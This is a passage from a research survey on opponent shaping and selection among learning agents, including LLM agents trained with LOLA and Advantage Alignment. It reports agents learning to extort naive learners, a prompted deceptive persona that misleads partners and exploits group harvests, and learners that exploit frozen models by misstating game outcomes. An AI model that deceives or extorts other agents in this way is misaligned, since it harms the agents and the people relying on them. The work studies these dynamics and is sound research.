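Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the idea with a method called LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of two agents, and V₁ and V₂ their expected rewards. A naive learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the partner's expected next update, a step of size η that raises V₂. To a good approximation, the LOLA learner moves in the direction

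∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

Here ∇₁V₁ is the naive learner's update. In the added term, ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 gains from changes in its partner's parameters, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1 can alter the direction in which its partner learns.

Suppose two agents both play ALLD in the running example, in a game with no end, and each can adjust its reciprocity and its forgiveness. If agent 1 has reciprocity r, each additional act of cooperation by its partner changes the partner's payoff by 3r − 1, so at r = 0 the partner loses by cooperating. The naive update doesn't change agent 1's reciprocity, because a partner that never cooperates gives it nothing to reciprocate. But raising r increases the partner's payoff from cooperating at a rate of 3, and each act of cooperation by the partner adds 3 to agent 1's payoff. The added term is therefore 9η for reciprocity. It is negative for forgiveness,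 so agent 1 starts to move from ALLD towards TFT.

In Foerster and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gave each player −1 per round and mutual defection gave −2. Pairs using Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) ended up playing tit-for-tat with 81% probability, compared with 21% for pairs of naive learners. The LOLA pairs averaged −1.06 per round and the naive pairs −1.98. When the learners estimated their gradients from sampled play, the LOLA pairs averaged −1.17.

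LOLA also did well in mixed pairs. A LOLA learner earned −1.28 against a naive learner, which earned −1.54. Two naive learners earned −1.99 each, and two LOLA learners earned −1.04 each. An agent would therefore do better with LOLA than with naive learning, whichever method its partner used. A more elaborate learner, which assumed that its partner used LOLA, gained nothing from that assumption. However, Foerster and colleagues tried to exploit LOLA only with gradient-based methods, and they warned that agents using a broader search might succeed.

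LOLA is hard to use outside small games. The learner needs its partner's parameters, or an estimate of them. In a game where two agents collect coins and harm each other by taking coins of the other's colour, LOLA learners picked up their own colour about 80% of the time when they had their partner's parameters, but only about 60% when they had to estimate them. Piche and colleagues add that LOLA's computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

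### Why shaping can end in extortion

*COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA is inconsistent because each learner assumes its partner is naive, even when the partner is another LOLA learner. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, explain why such learners sometimes cooperate anyway.

In one experiment, agents were trained to maximize their total reward over a series of matches with a naive partner that updated its strategy after each match. These learning-aware agents learned to extort the naive learners, even when they started out always defecting. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, both became cooperative.

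The condition for self-interested learning helps explain this change. An agent gains by cooperating more if its partner's degree of reciprocity exceeds c/b. The (0.6, 0) extortioner in the running example has a degree of reciprocity of 0.6, well above the threshold of one third. When two of these extortioners play each other, each earns only 1 but would gain 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8 from every additional act of cooperation, so learning makes both more forgiving.

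Learning-aware agents came to cooperate with one another in groups that also included naive learners, but groups made up only of learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. The naive learners give learning-aware agents a reason to switch from defection to extortion. Learning-aware agents that extort then have a reason to cooperate when they meet other extortioners.

LOLA combines the two incentives in a single calculation. The learner simulates its partner taking some naive learning steps, starting from the partner's real parameters. If it simulates only a few steps, the partner still resembles an extortioner, and the pair learns to cooperate. If it simulates many, the partner becomes an easily influenced naive learner, and each agent tries to extort the other. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed this by training a new naive learner against a policy produced with 20 look-ahead steps,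 and the policy extorted the learner.

### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, removed the need to simulate a partner's updates with a method that uses advantages. An agent's advantage in a round is the total reward it expects given the moves just made, minus the total it expected before anyone moved, so a positive advantage means the round went better than expected.

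Ordinary policy gradient makes an action more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage. For agent 1, Advantage Alignment replaces that advantage in round t with

A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) × Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k), summed over earlier rounds k < t,

where A₂ is the partner's advantage, γ is a discount factor that gives recent rounds more weight, and β sets the strength of the added term. The method assumes that the partner tries to maximise its own reward and chooses actions more often when they have a higher expected value for it. If an earlier move by the partner helped agent 1, agent 1 should make that move pay off for the partner by helping it now. If the earlier move hurt, agent 1 should make it costly.

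Training favours actions that help the partner and discourages actions that harm it when the sum of past advantages is positive, and does the reverse when the sum is negative. If both agents in the running example cooperate at random half the time, each earns an average of 2 per round, and cooperating gives an agent an average advantage of −0.5 and its partner one of +1.5. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the signal for cooperating then depends on the previous round as follows (the effects of earlier rounds average out to zero).

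| Previous round | Agent's advantage in that round | Signal for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | +1 | +0.7 |
| Only the partner cooperated | +2 | +1.9 |
| Only the agent cooperated | −2 | −2.9 |
| Both defected | −1 | −1.7 |

The agent learns tit-for-tat (TFT), cooperating after its partner cooperates and defecting after its partner defects. Without the added term, the signal would be −0.5 in every row. In this example, the agent learns to cooperate after a round of mutual cooperation only if β exceeds about 0.41.

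Duque and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained networks, which played much like TFT in the prisoner's dilemma. They also proved that LOLA's update can take a similar form, a product of the two agents' advantages, and that the added term is zero at any Nash equilibrium. Advantage Alignment therefore does not push agents out of either a cooperative equilibrium or mutual defection. The theorem does not show that agents return to cooperation after a disturbance. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes how the formula extends to larger groups, where the added term sums the advantages of all the other agents.

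### Results with language models

Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment to language models and used it to train Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct in eight separate runs per game. The table shows average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split for the agent on the left.

| | against summed-reward | against self-interested | against Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed-reward | 49.9 | 17.5 | 37.1 |
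| Self-interested | 50.6 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | 44.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 |

The Advantage Alignment agents earned less together than the summed-reward agents, but they lost far less to self-interested partners. In one match, an agent responded to a greedy proposal by making one itself, then cooperated again when its partner did.

If an operator copied agents according to these payoffs, a few self-interested agents could invade a summed-reward population, because they would earn 50.6 while the residents earned 49.9. They could not invade an Advantage Alignment population, where they would earn 30.0 and the residents 41.6. Summed-reward agents could not invade it either, because they would earn only 37.1. This would prevent the neutral drift by which unconditional cooperators spread among tit-for-tat players. Advantage Alignment agents could spread among self-interested ones only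 if they made up more than about 10% of the population.

In two of the eight runs behind these averages, the Advantage Alignment agents became greedy and together earned about as much as self-interested agents do, so the other six runs must have averaged about 46. The greedy runs may also account for much of the apparent exploitation of summed-reward agents. If so, the agents in the six successful runs would have less protection against drift.

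In Split No-Comm, the bargaining game without messages, Advantage Alignment agents averaged 109.8 when paired with each other, about 86% of the maximum. Against an agent that always claimed everything, they earned 82.0 and their opponent earned 86.5. An unconditional cooperator earned only 68.3 against the same opponent, which earned 141.7.

Piche and colleagues also tried instructing an untrained model to play TFT. The model did so in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate robustly in the two bargaining games.

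### Can a new learner exploit the trained agents?

A more demanding test gives an opponent time to search for weaknesses. As described earlier, a Qwen agent trained on its own reward learned to exploit a frozen GPT-OSS-120B. In a single run, another learner began to exploit OpenAI's GPT-5 nano after about 150 training steps, again by misstating which hand won. GPT-5 nano also ran at low reasoning effort.

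Piche and colleagues then trained new self-interested agents against frozen Advantage Alignment agents, in eight runs. The new agents learned to cooperate, because greed provoked retaliation and earned them less. The same training method makes models greedy when they train against copies of themselves. The main difference here was that the partner retaliated against greed and did not learn.

The cooperative agent was frozen throughout, so the test shows that it can resist exploitation but does not show whether its cooperation would survive further learning. If it had kept training on its own reward, it might have become more forgiving or lost its reciprocity through noisy updates, and its partner could then have learned to exploit it. Nobody has reported what happens when an agent learns to cooperate through Advantage Alignment and then trains without the added term.

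### What the method needs

Piche and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and ran each version three times. The table gives the average reward when agents play copies of themselves.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No earlier versions as partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison within groups | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
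| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Every run without the added term became greedy. With it, agents still needed practice against earlier versions to cooperate in Split No-Comm, but not in Trust-and-Split. Comparing each game only with others in its group, which had the same random starting conditions, mattered most in Trust-and-Split, where hidden hands and messages make rewards noisy.

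The two greedy runs may reflect technical problems more than incentives. In the poorly performing runs, the probabilities computed by the training software drifted from those used to generate the text, and the agents stopped following the required format. The method also failed with Olmo 3, another open model of similar size. All three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text, although the researchers had not adjusted the settings for that model.

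The strength of the added term, β, also has to be tuned. If β is too small, agents become greedy. If it is too large, an agent can raise its training signal by doing badly itself and then harming its partner, because its own negative past advantage multiplied by the partner's negative advantage gives a positive number.

Advantage Alignment also requires the partner's rewards, but only during training. A developer that trains both agents has these rewards, while competing companies would have to share or estimate them.

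### Cooperation from working out who the partner is

Weis and colleagues trained agents against the mixed pool of learners and random fixed strategies described earlier, and the agents learned to cooperate without a special update or access to their partners' rewards. They used ordinary reinforcement learning and, separately, a method in which the agent plans with a model that predicts the rest of the match. They then reproduced the process in stages to find out why it led to cooperation.

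First, they trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. The agent learned to switch to the best reply within a match, which made it a kind of naive learner, although it adapted by using its memory of the match rather than by changing its parameters.

Next, they froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, because it could exploit the frozen agent's adaptability to get it to cooperate on unfair terms. Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other. Each adapted to the other's pressure within the match, which led to more cooperation, and their parameter updates then reinforced that cooperation. In the mixed pool, these steps happen together. Varied partners teach agents to adapt, adapting makes them vulnerable to extortion, and mutual extortion leads to cooperation.

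Two changes to the training removed the cooperation. Agents that trained only against another learner ended up defecting. So did agents that met the full variety of partners but were told at the start of each match either their fixed partner's strategy or that they were facing a learner. Because these agents did not have to work out their partner's strategy from its moves, they had less reason to develop the adaptability that lets partners influence one another.

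The last stage also gives some evidence about whether cooperation survives continued learning. When Weis and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning, pairs of extortioners first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to defection, depending on the random seed, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. These pairs no longer met fixed strategies. Agents in the mixed pool did meet them, and ended up cooperating. Varied partners may help maintain cooperation as well as create it, perhaps because agents keep using their responses to defection, though the experiment did not test this explanation separately.

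### How many shaping agents a group needs

In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) studied groups of three to five agents. Some were naive learners, and others were trained to shape learners over 1,000 successive matches. In their prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowered an agent's own reward by 1 and raised every other agent's by 2. The group's total reward was highest when about a third of the agents were shapers. When shapers became a majority, total reward fell because they exploited the remaining naive learners too heavily.

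With so few agents, "a third" means one or two shapers, so the figure is a rough guide at best. The best share of shapers also depended on the game. In a snowdrift game, where one agent's work is enough to benefit everyone, additional shapers raised the total by coordinating which naive learner did the work. Additional shapers brought no improvement in a stag hunt or in a game about preserving a shared resource, both of which generally needed a majority to cooperate.

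A single shaper among naive learners often raised the group's total reward, but the benefit shrank as the group grew. Souly and colleagues therefore suspect that shaping may not work well in large groups. Like Meulemans and colleagues, they found that a mixture of naive and shaping agents can do better in a prisoner's dilemma than shaping agents alone.

### Update rules that a computer discovers

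A developer can also train the learning rule itself. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, using a small neural network that takes in an agent's experience after each match and outputs a change to its strategy. The network receives the moves and the agent's own payoffs, but not the partner's parameters, learning rule or rewards. They trained it to maximise the agent's reward over a lifetime of 100 matches. The partner was a copy of the agent in 40% of lifetimes, a naive learner in 40%, a near-constant cooperator in 10% and a near-constant defector in 10%.

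The resulting agent behaved very differently with different learners in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. After 50 matches, a naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and the agent in only 16.4%. These rates imply payoffs of about 4.4 per round for the agent and 0.6 for the learner, although the learner would have earned at least 1 by always defecting. When Lee and colleagues froze the agent's strategy after the first match, the naive learner cooperated only 14.1% of the time, so the agent had secured cooperation by changing its strategy over time.

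Two copies of the agent cooperated in 93.4% of rounds overall and 99.8% by the end, and agents from different training runs cooperated similarly. Both agents started with random strategies and kept learning, so cooperation developed and lasted as they updated their strategies, at least over this period, although the rule for making those updates stayed fixed.

However, the training partly rewarded this outcome, because in matches between copies each agent received the average of the two payoffs as its reward. The experiment therefore does not show that self-interest alone would have led the copies to cooperate.

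The agent had the highest average score in the prisoner's dilemma tournament, although it earned less than its partner in six of its eight pairings. The approach worked less well in the coin-collecting game, where the learned rule was almost identical to ordinary policy gradient. The tournament did not include Advantage Alignment, because Lee and colleagues' reproduction of it failed their checks. They were reproducing the original method on small games, not the version for language models, but the failure is another sign that the method may be hard to get working.

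### When shaping serves exploitation

A serious objection to teaching agents to influence their partners' learning is that the same method also teaches them to exploit it. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) demonstrated this with two copies of Gemma-2-2b-it. One copy, a naive learner, updated after every 20-round match. The other, the shaper, updated only after five matches, on the total reward from all of them, and saw a running count of past outcomes.

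In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper ended up earning 3.96 per round and the naive learner 0.10. Two naive learners playing each other earned 1.00 each. The shaper cooperated often early in training, then sharply reduced its cooperation, held it steady while its partner kept cooperating, and finally lowered it again. Giving an ordinary learner more information about past moves did not produce the same effect, so the exploitation depended on training across the partner's updates.

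The same method produced cooperation when the shaper's payoffs favored it. In a stag hunt, two naive learners averaged 1.30 each, while a shaper and a naive learner earned 3.96 each. Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest payoff. Every run then ended in mutual cooperation, and the naive learner earned 2.86. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs worked less well, because in the resulting equilibrium the shaper cooperated while its partner defected.

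These experiments used one small model, simple two-player games and single-word moves, so they do not show how easily agents could shape each other in open-ended work. But the shaper influenced its partner only through play, so the risk does not depend on access to the partner's parameters. The partner's loss also varies. Foerster and colleagues' naive learner earned less than its LOLA partner but more than it would have earned against another naive learner, whereas the Gemma learner would have done better by always defecting.

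Developers who want cooperation to last therefore have to protect agents from two kinds of exploitation. Partners that learn can exploit a frozen agent that cooperates unconditionally, and partners that shape other agents' learning can exploit one that keeps learning naively. Freezing a reciprocal agent prevents others from changing its parameters, but partners may still be able to extort it if it adapts within a match, as happened to Weis and colleagues' frozen agent.

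## Imitation, replacement and market selection among language-model agents

Freezing an agent's weights stops its partners from changing them, but its operator can still replace the agent. A company may switch to a model that earns more, users may copy a successful colleague's prompt, and a firm whose agent loses money may shut it down. These choices change which models, prompts and strategies are in use without changing any model's weights, so cooperation can disappear even if every cooperative agent still behaves as its developer intended.

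Researchers usually study selection among language-model agents in two steps. They have each type of agent play every other type and record the average payoffs in a table. Then they run the replicator equation or a Moran process on the table to see which types spread. The second step takes little compute because it needs no further calls to a language model, but it can only use the payoffs recorded in the first.

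### A worked example with three personas

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, play 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A line in each agent's prompt gave it a persona that its partner could not see. Neutral agents were told to maximise their payoff, benevolent agents not to deceive or take advantage of anyone, and deceptive agents to mislead their partner for their own benefit. The experimenters flipped one move in ten at random and let the agents exchange one-sentence messages. The table shows the average payoff per round to the persona on the left.

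| | against neutral | against deceptive | against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Each column shows what a rare mutant of each type would earn among residents of one type, and so whether it could invade. Neutral residents earn 2.33 from one another. A deceptive mutant among them earns 1.69 and dies out, while a benevolent one earns 2.34, just enough to spread. Benevolent residents earn 1.90, and neither a neutral mutant (1.84) nor a deceptive one (1.63) can invade. Deceptive residents earn 1.45, and both other types can invade. Because the benevolent persona earns the most in every column, the replicator equation leads to an entirely benevolent population from any starting mix that includes some benevolent agents.

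Selection on this table removes the neutral agents, which lowers the average payoff from 2.33 in a neutral population to 1.90 in a benevolent one. The benevolent agents never broke a promise to cooperate, but they intended to cooperate in only 33% of rounds. In matches between the two types, the benevolent agent earned 0.50 more per round than its neutral partner. Their payoffs differ only when one cooperates and the other defects, which puts them 5 points apart, so the benevolent agent must have cooperated 10 percentage points less often.

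The advantage of 0.01 is also small enough for chance to matter. In a population of 20 under the Moran process, with fitness equal to payoff, a single benevolent mutant has a 6.2% chance of taking over a neutral population, and a neutral mutant has a 3.6% chance of taking over a benevolent one, compared with 5% for each by chance alone. If these were the only two types and mutations were rare, the population would be benevolent about 63% of the time. Drift from neutral to benevolent raises a single deceiver's chance of taking over from 0.3% to 0.9%. This weakens the defence against deceivers but does not let them invade, whereas drift from tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation does allow invasion.

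The table is uncertain because it rests on 15 games per pairing. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues resampled the games 2,000 times, a benevolent population with messages was stable in 70% of the resulting tables. Without messages, a benevolent population was stable in only 21% and a neutral one in 86%, so which persona wins can depend on whether the agents can talk. Messages also raised the chance that neutral agents would return to cooperation after mutual defection, from 9% to 22%.

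### Strategies that models write in advance

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for complete strategies instead of single moves. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in ordinary language, and ChatGPT-4o turned them all into Python programs. The programs played 1,000-round matches with the same payoffs as in the persona experiment. In the Moran process, each of 12 agents had one of the three attitudes and drew a new strategy with that attitude for every match. A run ended when all 12 shared an attitude.

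Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both studies used three prompts. One described the game directly, one disguised it as a situation such as a trade negotiation, and one asked the model to criticise and rewrite its first strategy. The table shows how often aggressive agents took over, as a range across all combinations of model and prompt.

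| Starting population | Expected by chance | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 aggressive | 33% | 4–19% | 2–27% |
| 4 of 12 aggressive, 10% of moves flipped | 33% | 15–37% | 14–40% |
| 8 of 12 aggressive | 67% | 35–66% | 12–65% |
| 8 of 12 aggressive, 10% of moves flipped | 67% | 41–63% | 52–77% |

Without flipped moves, aggressive agents did worse than chance in every case. The newer study reports a cooperative bias in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, meaning that cooperative agents won more often than aggressive or neutral ones. Neutral agents won most often in the other two, in one case by 4 runs out of 500. The count is less informative than it looks because cooperative and neutral strategies were nearly the same. Most resembled tit-for-tat, and ChatGPT-4o's earned between 2.99 and 3.00 against one another with the direct prompt, so which of the two types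 won was largely due to chance. It may not matter much which won, since both retaliated to a similar degree, cooperating with aggressive partners in 37% and 42% of rounds.

In a later experiment, the count changed with the model that wrote the agents' code. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, tested four Chinese models and had GPT-5.4 Mini write all the code, so that differences in programming ability could not affect the comparison. Cooperative agents won most often in 6 of 12 combinations, but in 9 of 12 when a different model wrote the code. Aggressive agents never won more than 23% of the runs that started from equal numbers without flipped moves. The evidence that aggression does poorly in this setting is therefore much stronger than the evidence that cooperation beats neutrality.

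Aggression did best when it was already common. With the direct prompt, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 1.81 against one another, while the other types earned 1.55 against them, so a few cooperative agents could not invade. If 8 of 12 agents are aggressive, each aggressor meets 7 other aggressors and 4 agents of other types, and averages 1.94. The other types also average 1.94, because each of them meets all 8 aggressors and only 3 agents that cooperate reliably. Aggressive agents won 66% of these runs, almost the same as their starting share. In a very large population with the same proportions, the payoffs in the table would give the other types 2.03 and the aggressors only 1.93, so cooperation would spread.

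Prompts changed the outcome as much as the choice of model did. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its strategies, aggressive agents won 23% of the runs that started with equal numbers of each type, up from 2% with the direct prompt. They won 59% of the runs that started with an aggressive majority, up from 12%. But the rewritten strategies were much less aggressive, and earned 2.43 from one another instead of 1.00. Rewriting therefore made an aggressive takeover more likely but far less damaging.

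In the newer study, moves flipped by mistake helped aggressors in all 12 combinations when the types started in equal numbers. Willis and colleagues suggest that mistakes hide mild aggression, because a partner cannot tell an occasional deliberate defection from an accident.

### Groups in which nobody can single out a defector

A year later, the same research group reached a much bleaker conclusion in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The study simulated 512 users, each of whom chose a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to act either collectively or selfishly. The models again wrote their strategies in advance. Users played in random groups of 4 or 64, then each compared earnings with another user chosen at random. They were more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if that user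 had earned more. Occasional mutations changed a user's model or attitude.

The agents played three games for 20 rounds each. In the public goods game, contributions double and everyone shares them equally. In the collective-risk game, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes. In the common-resource game, heavy use depletes a stock that would otherwise grow back. The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare ranges from 0% for the lowest possible total payoff to 100% for the highest.

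| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective users, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Collective users, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |

If payoffs had no effect on copying, half the users would be collective on average. The share exceeded half only in the common-resource game with groups of 4, so selection favoured the collective attitude only there. In the small public goods groups, welfare held up somewhat better than the collective attitude, partly because Gemini's "selfish" strategies contributed fairly often.

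Larger groups make cooperation harder in several ways. A player who contributes 1 to the public good gets back 0.50 in a group of 4 but 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups sometimes consist entirely of collective users, who then earn a lot and attract imitators. When half of all users are collective, this happens in 1 in 16 groups of 4 and practically never in groups of 64.

Retaliation is also less precise here than in the two-player experiments, because the agents saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round and could not punish one defector without also hurting everyone who had cooperated. GPT-5.4 Mini's results illustrate how much this can matter. In the two-player study, it produced the highest share of cooperative takeovers, 70%, after rewriting its strategies. In groups of 64, its selfish strategies took over, reaching 65% of users in the public goods game and 80%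 in the collective-risk game. The game is not the only possible reason, since the prompts and the length of play also differed, but a model's results in one setting clearly predict its results in the other poorly.

The persona experiment supports the same conclusion without changing the model or the personas. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also had groups of four choose each round between harvesting apples and cleaning up the pollution that stops apples from growing. When the agents could exchange messages, a lone deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 7.13 per round, while the others earned 1.38 each. Groups of only neutral and benevolent agents averaged about 2.1 per agent, so the deceptive persona would spread. In the two-player game, it could not invade either the neutral or the benevolent type.

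Messages made this exploitation worse. Without messages, the deceiver earned 3.76 and the others 2.14. The deceiver had promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested, and its partners did more of the cleaning when they could read such promises. The partners could not exclude the deceiver from the harvest, so they could punish it only by letting the apples fail for everyone.

### Why the size of the population matters too

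*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) keeps the group that plays together at six agents and varies the size of the population whose members compete to be copied. It tests Qwen3-235B, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna in another collective-risk game. Each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes less than 120 in total, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p.

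The researchers measured payoffs in groups that mixed two models in every proportion, then calculated which model would spread if agents tended to copy those that earned more. In a population of one six-agent group, selection most favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed slightly less than its share. Under this selection, groups reached the target 47% of the time at p = 0.9, compared with 76% if models were chosen at random. In a population of 30, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk.

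A simplified version of their behaviour shows why. Suppose Gemini agents contribute 2 units in every round, and Qwen agents contribute 2 in every round except the last, when they contribute nothing. In the actual games, Qwen skipped the last round in 92% of cases where the group needed one more round of equal shares. Under these assumptions, a group of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent would collect 118 units and miss the target by 2. At p = 0.9, each agent would have a 10% chance of keeping its remaining units, so the Qwen agent's 22 units would be worth 2.2 on average and each Gemini agent's 20 would be worth 2.0. A group of six Gemini agents would have met the target and kept 20 units each.

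If those six are the whole population, the Qwen agent earns the most and is the most likely to be copied, even though it has cost every agent about 18 units. In a population of 30, a Gemini agent has only a 17% chance of being grouped with the Qwen agent in each game, so Gemini agents average 16.9. Even with seven agents, they average 5.0, compared with 2.2 for Qwen. This fits the calculation by Huynh and colleagues, in which the favoured model changed at seven or eight agents. At p = 0.1, the expected loss from missing the target is so small that the Qwen agent earns 19.8 and the Gemini agents 19.7 even in a population of 30. This also fits the calculation, in which selection favoured Qwen at low risk.

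This agrees with the calculation for ChatGPT-4o's strategies, where cooperation would also do better in a larger population. An agent in a small population can improve its rank by hurting its rivals, but in a large population it can't affect most of them. An operator who ranks agents within a single team therefore rewards different behaviour from one who compares agents across many teams.

Selection favored Gemini at higher risk because its usual equal-share contribution happened to suit the situation, not because it responded soundly to risk. It contributed the same amount even at zero risk, when contributing could only lower its payoff. Grok 4.20 contributed far more than its share and earned less than every other model it played with. The ranking was stable when the researchers resampled the games or made selection stronger, but it changed under weak selection or when they removed one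 of the candidate models. The selection analysis used only the original prompt, and a different prompt could also change the ranking. When the researchers told the models that only their own payoff mattered, Qwen's average contribution fell from 18.4 to 8.2, while Gemini's stayed at 20.

### Traits that no one rewarded

The studies so far fixed the set of types at the start. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* let new prompts appear, but it did not use a social dilemma. Twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, which differed only in their system prompts, answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market charged 500 for a wrong answer, while the other charged nothing for wrong answers but 1 for each token of output. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a prompt that Claude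 had adapted from that of one of the five most profitable survivors.

The average agent initially lost heavily in both markets. In the first, it lost about 215 per round at 37% accuracy and needed 80% to break even. In the second, it used 309 tokens per answer and lost 209 per round. The two populations then adapted in opposite directions.

| | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
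|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No payments, random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, even though nobody paid the agents to be wrong. Agents that wrote out their working used more tokens and also got more answers right, so removing the agents with high token use also removed the accurate ones. Surviving prompts contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory". In 8 of the 10 runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. The agents did not plan this, since they never saw the payment rule, their balances or any feedback on their answers.

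Cooperation could change in the same indirect way. If agents that reason at length are also better at recognising when cooperation benefits them, charging for tokens might make a population less cooperative even if no payment depends on how agents treat one another. The market experiment does not test this, but it shows that an operator who tracks only the trait being priced can miss a large change in another trait.

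In the third row, accuracy rose to 67% with no selection, so when language models rewrite one another's instructions, a rise in accuracy may not be due to selection. With only ten runs, this rise could be due to chance, but Claude may also tend to add advice about working carefully whenever it rewrites a prompt. In Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), the top-earning half of the agents survived each generation. Cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, fell among GPT-4o agents and did not rise reliably among Gemini 1.5 agents. The experiment had no condition with random removal, so selection may not have caused these trends. The prompt also included the rule that the best-performing half would survive, so some agents may have changed their play in anticipation.

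*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* reports that cooperation can last through much longer runs of this kind. Fifty GPT-4o agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Their prompts were copied and mutated for 100 generations in English, French or Hindi. Cooperation persisted in every language and network, but its stability depended heavily on the shape of the network.

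### When agents learn while they are being selected

A fixed payoff table is accurate only if two types of agent always do as well against each other as they did when the researchers measured them. This is reasonable to assume for frozen models with fixed prompts, but not for agents that keep learning, because each update can change the payoffs during selection.

Suppose agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma always return cooperation and forgive a share q of defections. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, they earn 3 per round from one another, while a partner that always defects earns about 1 + 4q per round in a long match. When q is 0.2, the defector earns 1.8 and selection removes it. But self-interested learning among reciprocal agents can make them more forgiving, and once q passes 0.5, the defector earns more than 3 and can invade. A simulation using payoffs measured before this learning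 would still predict that selection removes defectors.

Learning can also favour cooperation. In the model of McAvoy and colleagues, the fair learning rule took over only if learners had enough time to adapt before selection, so a table measured before they had adapted would have shown cooperation losing.

Open-source games come closest to including adaptation in the payoff table. In these games, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing its moves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had pairs of Kimi-K2 agents rewrite their programs over ten stages, after seeing the partner's previous program and the results so far. Some agents aimed to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to do so with deception where it helped. Each entry in the payoff table was therefore an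 average over a period in which both agents were adjusting to each other.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner applied the replicator equation to two games and got different results. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive ones were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. In a grid game about collecting coins, the plain payoff maximisers took over whatever the starting mix. They suggest that cooperation did better in the prisoner's dilemma because strategies like tit-for-tat are effective and easy to write as programs, whereas the coin game also requires reasoning about space and time.

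Even here, adaptation stopped at the end of each match. The table contained the average result of ten stages, and agents that survived selection did not carry what they had learned into the next generation. The strategies written by ChatGPT-4o and Claude had a related limit. Each agent drew a new strategy for every match and selection acted only on the label, so an unusually exploitative program among the 25 labelled cooperative could not spread.

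Researchers could address both limits by letting agents keep their updated weights or strategies between generations and remeasuring the payoffs each time. They would also need a comparison group that learned in the same way but lost members at random, to separate the effects of selection from those of learning.

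## Matching, exploration and fixed cooperators

Most of the selection experiments with language models matched agents at random, used a fixed list of types and kept the same game throughout. Whether cooperation lasts can depend on any of these choices, even if the agents' training stays the same. It can also depend on whether some agents are kept fixed while the others adapt.

### Who meets whom

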